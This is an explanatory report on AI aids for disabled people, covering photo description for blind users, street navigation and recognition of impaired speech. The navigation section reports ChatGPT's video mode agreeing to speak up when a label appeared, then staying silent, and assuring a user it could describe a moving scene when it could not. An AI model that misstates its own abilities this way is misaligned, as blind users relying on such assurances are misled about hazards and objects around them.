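Faultless photos are a small part of what a description app receives. Garg and colleagues began with 14,398 VizWiz photos that contained text and that sighted people could describe. Only 18% met the standard for a faultless photo, and that 18% included photos with mild distortions, which they later removed. GPT-4.1's error rate was about 15 times as high on the faulty photos as on the faultless ones, so a test that used only faultless photos would have missed most of its mistakes.

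Testing models only on faultless photos can also lead a developer to choose the wrong one. Molmo was slightly more accurate than Llama on the faultless photos but eight percentage points less accurate on the faulty ones. A developer who wanted an open model to run on a user's own computer, for privacy, could have chosen Molmo for its results on the faultless photos.

The 75% figure for faulty photos is also biased, because the researchers excluded any photo whose product they couldn't identify. They would have had nothing to check the captions against. People take such photos in real use, and the tool may well guess what they show. Excluding these photos also makes the comparison with humans unfair to AI. The researchers could look products up online and were, by design, right about every photo in the set, but a volunteer glancing at the same photos would surely have missed some.

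Users can also retake a photo, which a test with one picture per product doesn't allow. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 63% of respondents said they usually needed two or three photos, and about two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good one was the hardest part. Nearly half said the whole process took two to four minutes. Retaking a photo works best if the user knows what was wrong with the last one, but only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew. One complained that it was hard to tell "if it's a lighting, placement, or angle issue."

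### Finding objects and sitting through long answers

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a University of Maryland study, examined what happens when people can try again. Mirchandani (2026) brought it wider attention in October 2026 with *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles*. Eleven blind people used Be My AI versions 6.0 to 6.3, first in a lab and then for ten days in daily life, for a total of 418 interactions. When a photo lacked the information the user needed or was too poor to read, sending more photos solved the problem 66% of the time.

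Participants asked at least one short follow-up question in most of the everyday conversations, and they considered 83% of those conversations successful. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 57% of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in the VisionPal study, because a conversation can succeed after several wrong answers, and a user can count it as a success without realising that the answer was wrong. One participant caught an error when the app gave the use-by date on a bag of salad as February 2024, because "I knew it couldn't be that old."

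In about a tenth of the everyday interactions, users asked where something was. Be My AI tended to give positions within the picture, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know exactly where the camera was pointing. An object at the top left of a photo could be at knee height if the user was holding the phone low. The app also avoided estimating distances, even when a participant asked it to guess how deep the snow was. One woman needed ten rounds of conversation to find the ranch dressing in her fridge.

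VisionPal's users had similar problems. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues judged roughly a third of GPT-4o's answers to location questions to be wrong or partly wrong, although there were only 21 such questions. In one case, the model gave the wrong position for a button on a car stereo.

The other common complaint about Be My AI was that its responses were too long. In a typical everyday interaction, the user entered 10 words and the app produced 160. Those 160 words take over a minute to hear at an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, although many screen reader users set their speech much faster. The app also described the whole photo before the user could ask anything. Six of the 11 participants found this a serious limitation, including a woman who had been looking for her keys and got "a bunch of information that I did not want."

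Shorter descriptions don't necessarily solve this. VisionPal limited its first description to one sentence, and one of its users said getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth". In Garg and colleagues' survey, the most frequent error was an accurate description that left out something critical. One respondent's app would read everything on a lipstick except the name of the colour. People complained about both long and short descriptions because the app wrote them before the user had said what they wanted. Letting people ask a question with the first photo would help with both complaints, at least when they already have a question in mind.

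### Other languages and cultures

Most of this evidence comes from people in the United States asking about American things in English. Garg and colleagues drew their main examples from brands in English-speaking countries, mostly American ones, because they expected the models to recognize these best. Their 98% is therefore probably close to the best case. A blind shopper in Athens or Hanoi relies on models that may have been trained on far fewer pictures of local brands.

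For *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025), Søgaard and his colleagues asked visually impaired people what they needed, then tested 13 freely available models, none newer than early 2025. According to Hildebrandt, models that worked reliably in English were less consistent in other languages, and some replied in English to questions in another language.

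For pictures that required cultural knowledge to understand, several models gave a reasonable general description but missed the names, symbols and text that gave the pictures their meaning. A description of a family ceremony might tell a blind person that people in bright clothes are standing around a table but not what they are celebrating, and it would still contain no hallucination by the strict definition.

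The models were also worse at recognising equipment that many blind people use than ordinary household objects, and most of them struggled to read braille from a photo. Further training improved some of these abilities, including reading braille. A more general problem was that models guessed when they didn't have enough information to answer. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* includes questions about videos by visually impaired people, and some of the questions can't be answered from the video. One model, LLaVA-Video, scored 78% on its best type of question and under 8% on the unanswerable ones.

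It is hard to say how far this carries over to the apps most people use. The open models in Garg and colleagues' experiment did much worse than the commercial ones on difficult photos, and the same may be true of difficult languages. Commercial models plausibly also do better in English, since developers train them on far more English than any other language, but the size of the gap could be very different.

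### Have newer models fixed this?

Models have improved a lot since these experiments. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a general test of AI models' visual weaknesses, includes several generations. On one of its measures, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%, while GPT-5 scored 65% and GPT-5.5 84%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are older than all of these except perhaps Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 57% and 75% from the two main studies are probably too low for a good app today. It's unclear by how much, because *Blind-Spots-Bench* doesn't use blind people's photos.

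Blur remains a problem even for the stronger models. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (October 2026) tested models on increasingly blurred greyscale photos of everyday objects and compared their results with sighted people's. Blur lowered every model's accuracy. The leading models, including versions of Gemini and Anthropic's Opus, lost about as much accuracy as people did, and no model tolerated more blur than people did.

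This is fairly encouraging, since the models seem to handle a blurred object about as well as a sighted helper would. It also suggests that better models won't be able to read every bad photo. For example, if blur has made the dose unreadable, the user will need to take another picture.

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 on scientific charts and found that rotating the image lowered the quality score of the descriptions by an average of 19.4 points, more than any other change. Low contrast lowered it by only 4 to 7 points. Rotation had this effect even though it removes no information from the image, which ought to make it easier to fix. In Garg and colleagues' product photos, rotation was the least harmful of the three main faults. Charts are full of small labels whose positions matter, so they may be a better guide than product photos to how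 models handle a sideways bank statement.

Some models also answer questions about images that are too blurred to make out. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three small open models on images blurred in stages. On many questions, the models kept giving the same answer even after the outlines of objects had become indistinguishable. These models are far weaker than the leading commercial ones, but small models are the easiest to run on a user's own device, which keeps the photos private.

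Video makes it possible to catch a bad view while the user can still correct it. For *VIABench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 47 hours of video, 94% of it from visually impaired people, with problems such as covered lenses, poor exposure and upside-down cameras. One of their tests is whether a model detects that the picture has become unreliable and tells the user to adjust the camera. They found that current models still struggle to give blind people comprehensive help, above all when a model has to speak up in time without being asked.

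## Can AI guide a blind person through streets?

AI can help a blind pedestrian read a sign or find a shop's door, but current description tools can't replace a white cane or a guide dog. The tools make mistakes, but the bigger problem is that traffic, unlike a tin of food, keeps moving while the user retakes a photo.

To walk safely, a person has to know what is in their path, how far away it is, what direction it is from them and whether it is moving. They need this information continuously and early enough to stop, even about things they haven't thought to ask about. A still photo captures only one instant, so it may show a car without revealing whether it is parked or approaching, and an AI model has to estimate distance from how large things look.

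### What canes, dogs and people provide

A white cane lets the user feel kerbs, steps and obstacles on the ground as soon as it touches them. Its range is short, though, and it misses anything above the waist, as *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) points out. That includes branches, overhanging signs and some open doors.

A guide dog steers its handler around obstacles and stops at kerbs and drop-offs, even if the handler has told it to go on. The handler still has to know the route and decide when to cross. Robot guides can't yet match the dog's judgement. *GuideTWSI* (2026) describes a four-legged robot, RDog, whose users travelled faster and collided with fewer things than with a cane. But it concludes that researchers have done too little work on getting robots to stop at drop-offs.

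Mobility training teaches people to use a cane, keep track of where they are and judge traffic by ear. A human visual interpreter on a video call can add information these skills don't provide, such as the name on a shopfront or the layout of an unusual junction. But the interpreter sees a slightly delayed picture from a badly aimed camera, and describing a changing scene quickly is hard mental work, as Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) note in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*. They list Aira's professional service at $65 a month.

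Blind people have a much better alternative to AI for navigating streets than for reading letters. An AI tool that replaces the cane has to beat a cheap, reliable device that its user has trained with, often for years.

### From the camera to the ear

A live-video assistant has to finish four steps before its user can act on anything.

1. The camera captures a frame. Walking shakes the camera, and the object that matters may be out of view. *Vid2Coach* (2025), which used Meta's smart glasses to coach blind people through practical tasks, had trouble with both motion blur and the narrow field of view.
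2. The app compresses the frame and sends it to a server, over a mobile connection that may be slow. In June 2026 Envision (2026), a maker of description tools, announced scene descriptions that run on the phone itself. This removes the upload, but the model has to be small enough to fit.
3. The model processes the image and starts generating words. In a conversational assistant, it usually waits for the user to finish a question first.
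4. A synthetic voice reads the words aloud, and the user has to listen to enough of them to understand.

If all this takes 3 seconds, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second has moved 4.2 metres since the camera captured the frame, and a car at 50 km/h has moved about 42 metres.

| Delay | Walker at 1.4 m/s | Car at 30 km/h | Car at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.7 m | 4 m | 7 m |
| 1 s | 1.4 m | 8 m | 14 m |
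| 2 s | 2.8 m | 17 m | 28 m |
| 3 s | 4.2 m | 25 m | 42 m |

Two seconds is a realistic response time for a good system. *OpenGlass* (2026), a research prototype that links smart glasses to a nearby computer, had a median response time of under 2 seconds over Wi-Fi. Half of the responses were slower than the median, and the designers don't guarantee a maximum.

Speech adds more delay. The sentence "There is a parked scooter on the pavement about three metres ahead of you" has 14 words. At 150 words a minute, it takes 5.6 seconds to say. In that time the walker covers 7.8 metres, so they have already passed the scooter or hit it. Faster speech would shorten the delay a lot, but a single "Stop" would still be better.

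*Sonar Glasses* (McBride, 2016) describes an older aid, spectacles that vibrate or make a sound when something is in front of the wearer's head or chest. The basic model detects objects up to 6 feet away, which a walker covers in 1.3 seconds. That can be enough warning because the wearer doesn't have to wait for a spoken sentence.

A walker can slow down or stand still while waiting for an answer, so for fixed obstacles the delay is often just a nuisance. At a road the walker can stop but the cars keep coming. Let the road be $w$ metres wide, the walker's speed $v_w$, the car's speed $v_c$ and the delay $\tau$. For the walker to get across before the car arrives, the car's distance when the camera captured the frame must have been at least

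$$D=v_c\left(\frac{w}{v_w}+\tau\right)$$

A person takes 5 seconds to cross a 7-metre road. If the model responds with no delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h has to be at least 69 metres away for the person to cross before it arrives. With a 3-second delay, the car has to be at least 111 metres away, and the model must detect it at that distance. In a frame 1,000 pixels wide, from a camera with a 70-degree view, the car would be about 12 pixels across. These distances leave no margin for a slow start, a second lane or a car that speeds up.

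### When the assistant stays silent

Chang and colleagues tested ChatGPT's live-video mode, which OpenAI had released in December 2024, with six blind people and two people with low vision. The participants used it in and around an unfamiliar building, accompanied by two researchers who stepped in when necessary. None of the nine tasks was to cross a road.

ChatGPT did well when the scene stood still. It correctly picked the chocolate bar with the most cocoa out of three, and it talked one man through tilting a label to remove glare. *I Can See Forever!* (2025), by another group, found similar strengths in a video assistant from the Chinese company Zhipu. Eight visually impaired users each completed 50% to 100% of a fixed set of tasks, and the failures were probably due to trouble telling similar objects apart.

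ChatGPT did not keep describing what it saw as the camera or an object moved, though all eight of Chang and colleagues' participants tried to get it to. One asked it to speak up when a bottle's main label came into view. ChatGPT agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. When another challenged it on this, ChatGPT assured him it could describe things as the camera moved. He panned the camera, heard nothing and remarked, "It's lying to me." A woman looking for her umbrella asked ChatGPT 18 times whether it was in view before she found it.

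*Sighted by Default* (2025) reports the same failure from one of its 15 visually impaired interviewees, who asked an AI assistant to announce when it recognised the door, then pointed the camera at the door for a long time without getting a response. Ten of the 15 stressed that delays in a changing environment risk failure or injury.

A user can question a wrong sentence but not silence, which could mean that the path is clear, that the model is still working, that the connection has dropped or that the assistant checks the path only when asked. The chance $d$ of noticing the error is close to zero unless the user's cane or hearing catches what the assistant missed.

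Some newer products offer running descriptions, but choosing when to speak remains difficult. This is the central test in VIABench, and Liu and colleagues found models weakest on it. As a model processes a video, it must warn of events that matter for navigation before they happen and otherwise stay quiet. Because most models only answer questions, the researchers ask the model at each frame to choose between alerting and not alerting, then record the probability it assigns to alerting.

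A lower alert threshold catches more hazards but also produces more false alarms. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, argues that developers must report both missed hazards and false alarms, since the two have different consequences. As an invented example, suppose an assistant checks the view once a second during a 30-minute walk, and ten of the 1,800 checks contain a hazard. If it catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other checks, the user hears 27 warnings, 18 of them false. Many people would turn it off with that many false alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.06% for only one warning in ten to be false.

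### Left, right and how far

A warning also has to give the right direction. Chang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear. It told one woman that there was a staircase behind her, although her camera was pointing forwards and the researchers' video showed no staircase behind her.

*Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) tested models by having them write walking instructions for simulated scenes, which people then scored. In one scene, the destination was 15 metres directly behind the user, at 6 o'clock. A typical bad answer began by telling the user to "turn left in the 1 o'clock direction", although 1 o'clock is slightly to the right. The answer scored 0.58 for direction and 0.42 for distance, but 0.83 for safety, perhaps because it also advised caution around vehicles and pedestrians, which sounds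 safe but doesn't help a person who has just turned the wrong way.

Instructions for blind walkers are also harder to write than ordinary route directions. *VLAN* (2026) requires models to give distances in steps, directions by the clock face and explicit warnings of risk. A small version of Llama 3.2 succeeded 18% of the time when guiding a blind person, compared with 56% when guiding a humanoid, the benchmark's closest task to ordinary route-following. Larger models would presumably do better.

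*Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance* (2026) compared larger but older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o performed best, but the models often miscounted obstacles in cluttered scenes and described objects in detail when the user needed to know where the objects were.

The most relevant recent test of AI on traffic is *OmniTraffic* (2026), though it wasn't designed for blind people. It gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about traffic in 12 simulated and two real settings, and gave ten ordinary people the same kind of test. The best model scored 98.9% on identifying which camera view it was looking at, but accuracy dropped sharply on the layout of junctions, the meaning of signals and how traffic changed over time. Overall, the models did much worse than the people. Newer models have probably narrowed this gap. But the models were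 weak at things a pedestrian has to judge at a crossing, and they didn't have to answer while someone was walking.

### Beeps instead of sentences

The more encouraging trials mostly use guidance that isn't given in sentences. Mobilio, a phone app from Harvard engineers, uses the phone's sensors and machine learning to guide its user with continuous, personalised beeps. Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* reports that in early tests, people using the app with a cane were faster and hit fewer obstacles than when they used Google Maps with a cane. Azania (2026), in *Harvard smartphone app guides the blind faster, with fewer collisions*, puts the gains at up to 13% in speed and 41% fewer indoor collisions. Because everyone had a cane throughout, the comparison fairly tests whether the app adds to the cane. It is much weaker evidence about traffic,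 since the collision figure comes from indoors.

Physics World reported on a wearable system that was compared with a cane. After training, users walked about as fast with the system as with a cane, turned more smoothly and found their way more efficiently. The tests only covered avoiding obstacles and walking through a maze, though, and the researchers call the system a prototype.

Google's *Running Guide agent* describes an assistant for blind and low-vision runners that uses a phone strapped to the chest and splits the work between a fast model and a slower one. The fast model, which only picks out the path, runs on the phone and produces directional ticking sounds and immediate "STOP" alerts. The slower language model looks at selected frames, such as those with a new obstacle, and produces short spoken messages ranked as danger, warning or notice. This is a sensible way to handle delay,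 because urgent alerts don't have to wait for the description. However, the announcement gives no rate of missed hazards or false alarms, so it doesn't support Google's promise of "total, unassisted confidence".

This field has long lacked evidence. In their systematic review, *Reporting Risks in AI-Based Assistive Technology Research*, Ahmadi, Lewis and Sukhai (2024) found that most AI aids with a testable prototype had never been tried on people with sight loss.

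### What the makers offer and rule out

Google's Guided Vision began rolling out in the Gemini Live assistant on 1 October 2026. Google says its uses include reading fine print, finding nearby objects, matching clothes and getting an overview of an unfamiliar room, according to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026). Aira helped train the feature, and more than 1,000 Aira testers tried it.

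Google warns people not to use Guided Vision for navigation, safe movement or detecting obstacles, or in place of a cane, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026). *OpenGlass* excludes street crossings, dense crowds and moving vehicles. ChatGPT's video mode also showed a warning against live navigation, but Chang and colleagues found that it disappeared quickly and that screen readers couldn't read it.

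Smart glasses keep the camera at eye level, which helps with aiming, but they don't solve the problem of delay. Unlike a cane, they also need charging, and the Meta glasses in *Vid2Coach* ran for only about 50 minutes on a charge. An interviewee in *Sighted by Default* called sudden device failure "unacceptable" because it leaves the user unsafe.

*Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026) reports that a December 2026 review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* identified two features that major commercial systems lack. One is a hazard interrupt, an urgent warning that cuts off whatever the device is saying. Without it, a description of a café's window display could still be playing as the user reaches an open cellar hatch. The other is a reliability cue for each output, which would distinguish a clearly read street sign from a guess about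 a distant one. A general warning in the terms of use can't make that distinction because it applies equally to both.

### Adding to the cane, or replacing it

In Chang and colleagues' study, participants with canes seldom asked ChatGPT about hallway obstacles that the cane would find. They asked about lifts and signs instead. When one woman with a little sight couldn't make out a building's glass doors, ChatGPT told her to head for the bright area, and she got there while listening for people coming in. Another participant said that such aids are "never going to replace good old-fashioned human mobility skills".

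In the jobs where AI is useful, the answer stays true for longer than the AI takes to give it, and something other than the AI can catch a mistake.

| Use | How long the answer stays true | What can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a street at home before the trip | Months | The walk itself |
| Reading a shop sign | Months | Asking inside |
| Finding an entrance | As long as the user stands still | Cane, hands, hearing |
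| Warning of a scooter on the pavement | Seconds, for someone walking | Usually the cane |
| Warning of a low branch | Seconds, for someone walking | Often nothing |
| Reading a pedestrian signal | Seconds | Traffic sounds, sometimes |
| Judging a gap between cars | About a second | Hearing, unreliably |

StreetReaderAI, a Google Research prototype, already addresses the use at the top of the table. It describes Street View images aloud and answers questions about them, so a blind person can learn a street's layout before setting out. AI can also help near the destination, where satellite navigation stops guiding the user. An interviewee in *Sighted by Default* complained that the navigation app announces arrival when "there are 20 shops here".

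Even in these uses, a talking assistant can make traffic harder to hear, though the user can stop walking before asking a question. *Technology for blindness and low vision*, a rehabilitation article, considers electronic aids beneficial but warns that people who take them up must be careful not to abandon their cane techniques.

Pedestrian signals are the hardest case to judge. At a junction with no audible signal, a blind person has to infer from the sound of the traffic when to cross, so a second opinion from an AI could be valuable. If the AI wrongly reports red, the walker only waits for another cycle, but if it wrongly reports green, or reports a green that ended 2 seconds ago, the walker may step in front of a car. It is therefore much safer to treat the AI's answer as a reason to wait than as a reason to cross, provided that the walker listens to the traffic as carefully as before.

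## Does AI understand impaired speech better than people do?

A speech recogniser further trained on one person's voice can make out severely impaired speech better than strangers can. Relatives and regular helpers are much harder to beat, because they can also watch the speaker's face, guess from the situation and ask the speaker to repeat something. General-purpose recognisers now work well on mild dysarthria but still fail on severe dysarthria.

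A person with dysarthria knows what they meant to say, so they can reject the recogniser's mistakes if they can hear or read its version. A blind person listening to a photo description doesn't know what the photo shows, so they can't check it in the same way.

### Why ordinary recognisers fail

A speech recogniser learns to match sounds to words from training recordings that contain very little dysarthric speech. Dysarthria can blur consonants, distort vowels, make the voice nasal and disrupt the rhythm of speech, as Alsayegh and Masood (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*. If someone's "t" sounds like a "d", the recogniser may write "down" for "town", and that mistake can cause errors in the words that follow.

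Long pauses cause trouble too. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial services on people with aphasia for *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*. Microsoft's default model stopped transcribing when a speaker paused, so they had to replace it with another.

Friends of a person with dysarthria use what they know about the speaker to understand them. Newer AI models accept written instructions along with audio, so they might be able to do the same. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) gave ten such models the speaker's diagnosis and, in some tests, clinicians' ratings of the speech. The transcripts changed little or got worse. In the two models they examined more closely, another speaker's clinical details had much the same effect as the correct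 ones, so the extra text evidently affected the models' output without the models using the information in it.

Further training on impaired speech cut one model's word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%, even for speakers whose voices weren't in the training recordings.

### Recognisers for everyone

Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial speech recognition services on TORGO, a public set of recordings by people with cerebral palsy or ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles). For mild dysarthria, the leading services had word error rates of about 1 to 2%, close to their results on typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service had an error rate above 51%. GPT-4o and Gemini, which use a large language model to process audio, did no better on severe dysarthria than conventional recognisers. GPT-4o sometimes switched to other languages, and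 telling it to transcribe word for word cut its error rate on severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9%.

TORGO has only eight speakers with dysarthria, two of them mild and four severe, so the percentages could be quite different for another eight people. Its recordings have also been public for more than a decade, and some of the companies may have trained on them. That would inflate the services' scores, so their real performance on severe speech would be even worse than the result suggests.

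The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, has collected recordings from many more people. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 22 teams submitted recognisers to be tested on people whose speech was not in the training data. The winner's word error rate was 8.11%, against 17.82% for a version of Whisper without further training. About three-quarters of the speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, which tends to make speech quiet, flat and breathy. The final test set included too few people with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke for the organisers to analyse them separately.

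The test speakers in the project's second challenge were more varied, and only 13 of the 193 had Parkinson's. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, report that their best entry had a word error rate of 11.7%, compared with 21.5% for the official baseline. They also grouped 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper had transcribed them, then tested a different recogniser before and after training it on impaired speech. The table covers only sentences that weren't in the training data and gives character error rates, which are calculated like word error rates but count letters instead of words.

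| How hard Whisper found the speaker | Speakers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Severe | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| Very severe | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% |

Training helped most with the speakers who were hardest to understand, but nearly a third of the characters in their transcripts were still wrong. An average over all 124 people would be a poor guide to whether the tool would work for someone in that group.

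Nguyen and colleagues also found that the choice of test sentences can make a recogniser look better than it is. For new speakers, the error rate was 2.6% on sentences that other people had read in the training data and 6.4% on new sentences. Part of that gap arose because the familiar sentences were often short commands, but among recordings of similar length, the error rate was still about 1.7 times as high for new sentences.

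### Training a recogniser on one voice

Paulo Condado, a researcher in Lisbon with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, personalised Whisper for himself. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how he did it.

Condado wrote 765 sentences in Portuguese and read them aloud into a webcam's microphone, producing 3 hours and 22 minutes of speech. Because he had written the sentences, he already had correct transcripts. He used 85% of the recordings to train the model and the rest to choose the best version.

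He didn't retrain the whole of Whisper, which would have taken far more memory and risked fitting the model too closely to a few hours of speech. He used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original numbers alone and trains a small correction to them. If $W$ is one of the original tables of numbers, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + 2BA$$

where $B$ is a table with only 8 columns and $A$ a table with only 8 rows. In the large version of Whisper, $W$ can have 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, or about 1.6 million numbers. $B$ and $A$ together have about 20,000. Condado ran the training on a single desktop computer.

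Condado's colleague Fernando Lobo wrote 100 test sentences without seeing the training sentences, and Condado recorded them on a different day. The large model's word error rate was 30.4% before training and 12.4% after.

Condado then built an app called AVoz. He presses a button, speaks, and presses it again. His own computer transcribes the recording, and the phone reads the text aloud in a synthetic voice, on average 1.85 seconds after he finishes (measured on a local network). He uses it for things like ordering coffee and explaining a research idea. He is an experienced programmer who built the tool for himself, so his success is only weak evidence of how easily others could do the same.

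Many people need far fewer recordings. At Google, Tobin and Tomanek (2021), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, built personal models for 195 people, training each person's model on different numbers of recorded phrases. They set a target word error rate of 15% for home commands such as "Turn on the radio", because Google Assistant carried out about 80% of commands correctly at that level. For conversational phrases, the target was 20%. The table shows the share of people whose model met the target.

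| Task and severity | No recordings | 50 phrases (about 4 minutes) | 250 phrases (18 minutes) | All recordings (median 2.1 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, mild | 45% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Commands, moderate | 10% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Commands, severe | 10% | 27% | 47% | 69% |
| Conversation, mild | 41% | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| Conversation, moderate | 16% | 46% | 70% | 86% |
| Conversation, severe | 17% | 26% | 48% | 52% |

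Someone with a mild impairment might reasonably stop recording after 50 phrases. A person with severe dysarthria would have to record many more to have a roughly even chance of getting a recogniser good enough for conversation. Today's models start out more accurate, so these people would probably need fewer recordings.

The times in the table also understate the effort of recording, because they include only time spent speaking. Tobin and Tomanek note that contributors to the same collection needed four to seven hours to record 1,500 phrases, since they had to start and stop each recording and move to the next prompt. Many people with impaired speech also have trouble using their hands, which can make these steps harder.

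Reading out sentences is also dull. A Czech teenager with severe dysarthria told researchers that it brought "a sense of futility". In response, Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write dialogues about the teenager's interests, with a synthetic voice playing one character and the teenager the other (*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*). These sessions yielded nearly twice as many words as the reading sessions. The project still took 137 sessions and almost 38 hours of recordings.

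A good enough general recogniser would spare people this effort. In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (2024), training a general model on many people's impaired speech cut its word error rate from 28.8% to 17.5%. An older type of model, personalised with each user's own voice, still did better on the same recordings, with an error rate of 11.3%.

### Recognisers against human listeners

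The best-known comparison with people is Green, MacDonald and colleagues' *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (2021), a Google study in which 432 people with impaired speech each recorded at least 300 short phrases. The median word error rate was 4.6% with personalised models and 31% with general ones. The personalised models also outperformed expert human transcribers, by a reported 9%. This probably means nine percentage points, since Green and colleagues describe other gains as "relative". The transcribers' error rate would then be roughly 14%. If the 9% is also a relative gain, their error rate was about 5%, and they nearly matched the models.

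The more recent *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech* (Zhang, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) tested human listeners and three leading general recognisers on much harder speech, from one Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria. Both the listeners and the general recognisers had average word error rates above 70%. Personalised models did far better, at just over 23%, but getting almost one word in four wrong can still make a conversation difficult.

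Neither result shows how a recogniser compares with someone who knows the speaker well, though the Czech study comes closer. The teenager in that study has dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe, and speaks only about 25 to 30 words a minute. Nadrchal and colleagues played 25 recordings of one to three words, shuffled and without context, to eight strangers and four of the teenager's assistants.

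The strangers' character error rate was 118% (it can exceed 100% because listeners can add letters as well as miss them). The assistants averaged 71%, and the personalised recogniser got 57%. The best assistant, at 42%, was clearly better than the recogniser, but was also one of the researchers, had prepared the recordings and knew what the teenager was likely to say.

In everyday life, the assistants do understand the teenager. They read lips, know what the conversation is about and check whether they have understood. The experiment allowed none of this, so it shows only that the recogniser could extract more from the sound alone than most familiar listeners could. A person choosing between the app and an assistant at the dinner table would be comparing the app with someone who can also use sight and memory.

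Condado's account is consistent with this. Lobo couldn't follow him when they first met, more than 25 years ago, but now understands him almost perfectly. Condado needs the app mostly for people who don't know him, many of whom stop trying to understand him. With a stranger behind a counter, the alternative is often to type slowly or go without, so a recogniser that gets seven words in eight right could be a large improvement.

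Short phrases are also easier to recognise than long conversations. In Tobin and Tomanek's study, 81% of speakers reached a word error rate of 10% or less on home commands, which averaged 3.2 words. Only 59% of those tested on conversational phrases did, even though they read these from a prompt. Zhang and colleagues say that spontaneous speech and longer sentences need more work. The Czech recogniser's character error rate rose from 43% in scripted dialogue to 64% in a spontaneous conversation.

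The Dutch and Czech studies each had one speaker, so they can show that personalisation is possible for very severely impaired speech but not how often it works. They also can't show how long a personalised model stays useful for someone with ALS, whose speech is likely to change after the recordings.

The Czech teenager was still fairly pleased with the recogniser, and said it understood them "essentially most of the time". It had trouble with the names of rockets and space shuttles, but the teenager pointed out that most people do too. This is surprisingly positive feedback for a system with such high error rates. One reason may be that the error rate counts missing accents and mix-ups between letters that sound alike, which a Czech reader can easily overlook.

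### Fewer errors, less meaning

Zheng and colleagues give an example of how word error rate can mislead. A speaker asked "how do you spell exercise". One recogniser wrote "how do you feel exercise", which has an error rate of 20%. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which has an error rate of 40% even though a reader would understand what the speaker wanted.

The challenge therefore also used a meaning-based score:

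$$\text{SemScore}=0.40\,E+0.28\,M+0.32\,P$$

$E$ measures whether the transcript preserves the logical content of the original, $M$ measures how similar the two are in meaning, and $P$ measures how similar they sound. The researchers chose the weights to match six people's ratings of how well they could understand the speaker from the transcript. "How do you feel exercise" scored 42%, and "how to spell exercise" scored 90%.

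However, the two measures ranked the challenge's leading systems almost identically, with a correlation of −0.96. Alsayegh and Masood also found that meaning-based scores mostly duplicated word error rates, although the scores did identify some badly transcribed sentences that kept part of their meaning. Word error rate is therefore a decent way to choose between recognisers, but a poor way to judge whether a particular sentence kept its meaning.

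How much an error matters also depends on how the text is used. If Condado says "I want ice cream" and the recogniser writes "I want I scream", the transcript looks ridiculous, but the synthetic voice reading it aloud sounds right. With a voice assistant, what matters is whether it does what the user asked. *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (2021) reports that none of 20 speakers could get the right interpretation for at least 80% of their home commands with the general model, but 60% could after training with 50 phrases each.

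Speech affected by aphasia doesn't always have one correct transcript. Someone might say "he he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball". Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia how software should transcribe such a sentence, and all six preferred the version without the false starts and repetitions. A speech therapist tracking recovery might want those kept. This choice can change which product looks best. Whisper beat Amazon's service when the researchers kept the hesitations but lost to it when they removed them.

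Neither kind of average reveals much about long invented passages. The 2025 challenge capped the error rate for each recording at 100%. If someone says "lights off please" and the recogniser adds 30 words that nobody spoke, the uncapped rate is 1,000%, but the capped rate is 100%, the same as if it had got all three words wrong.

### Sentences nobody said

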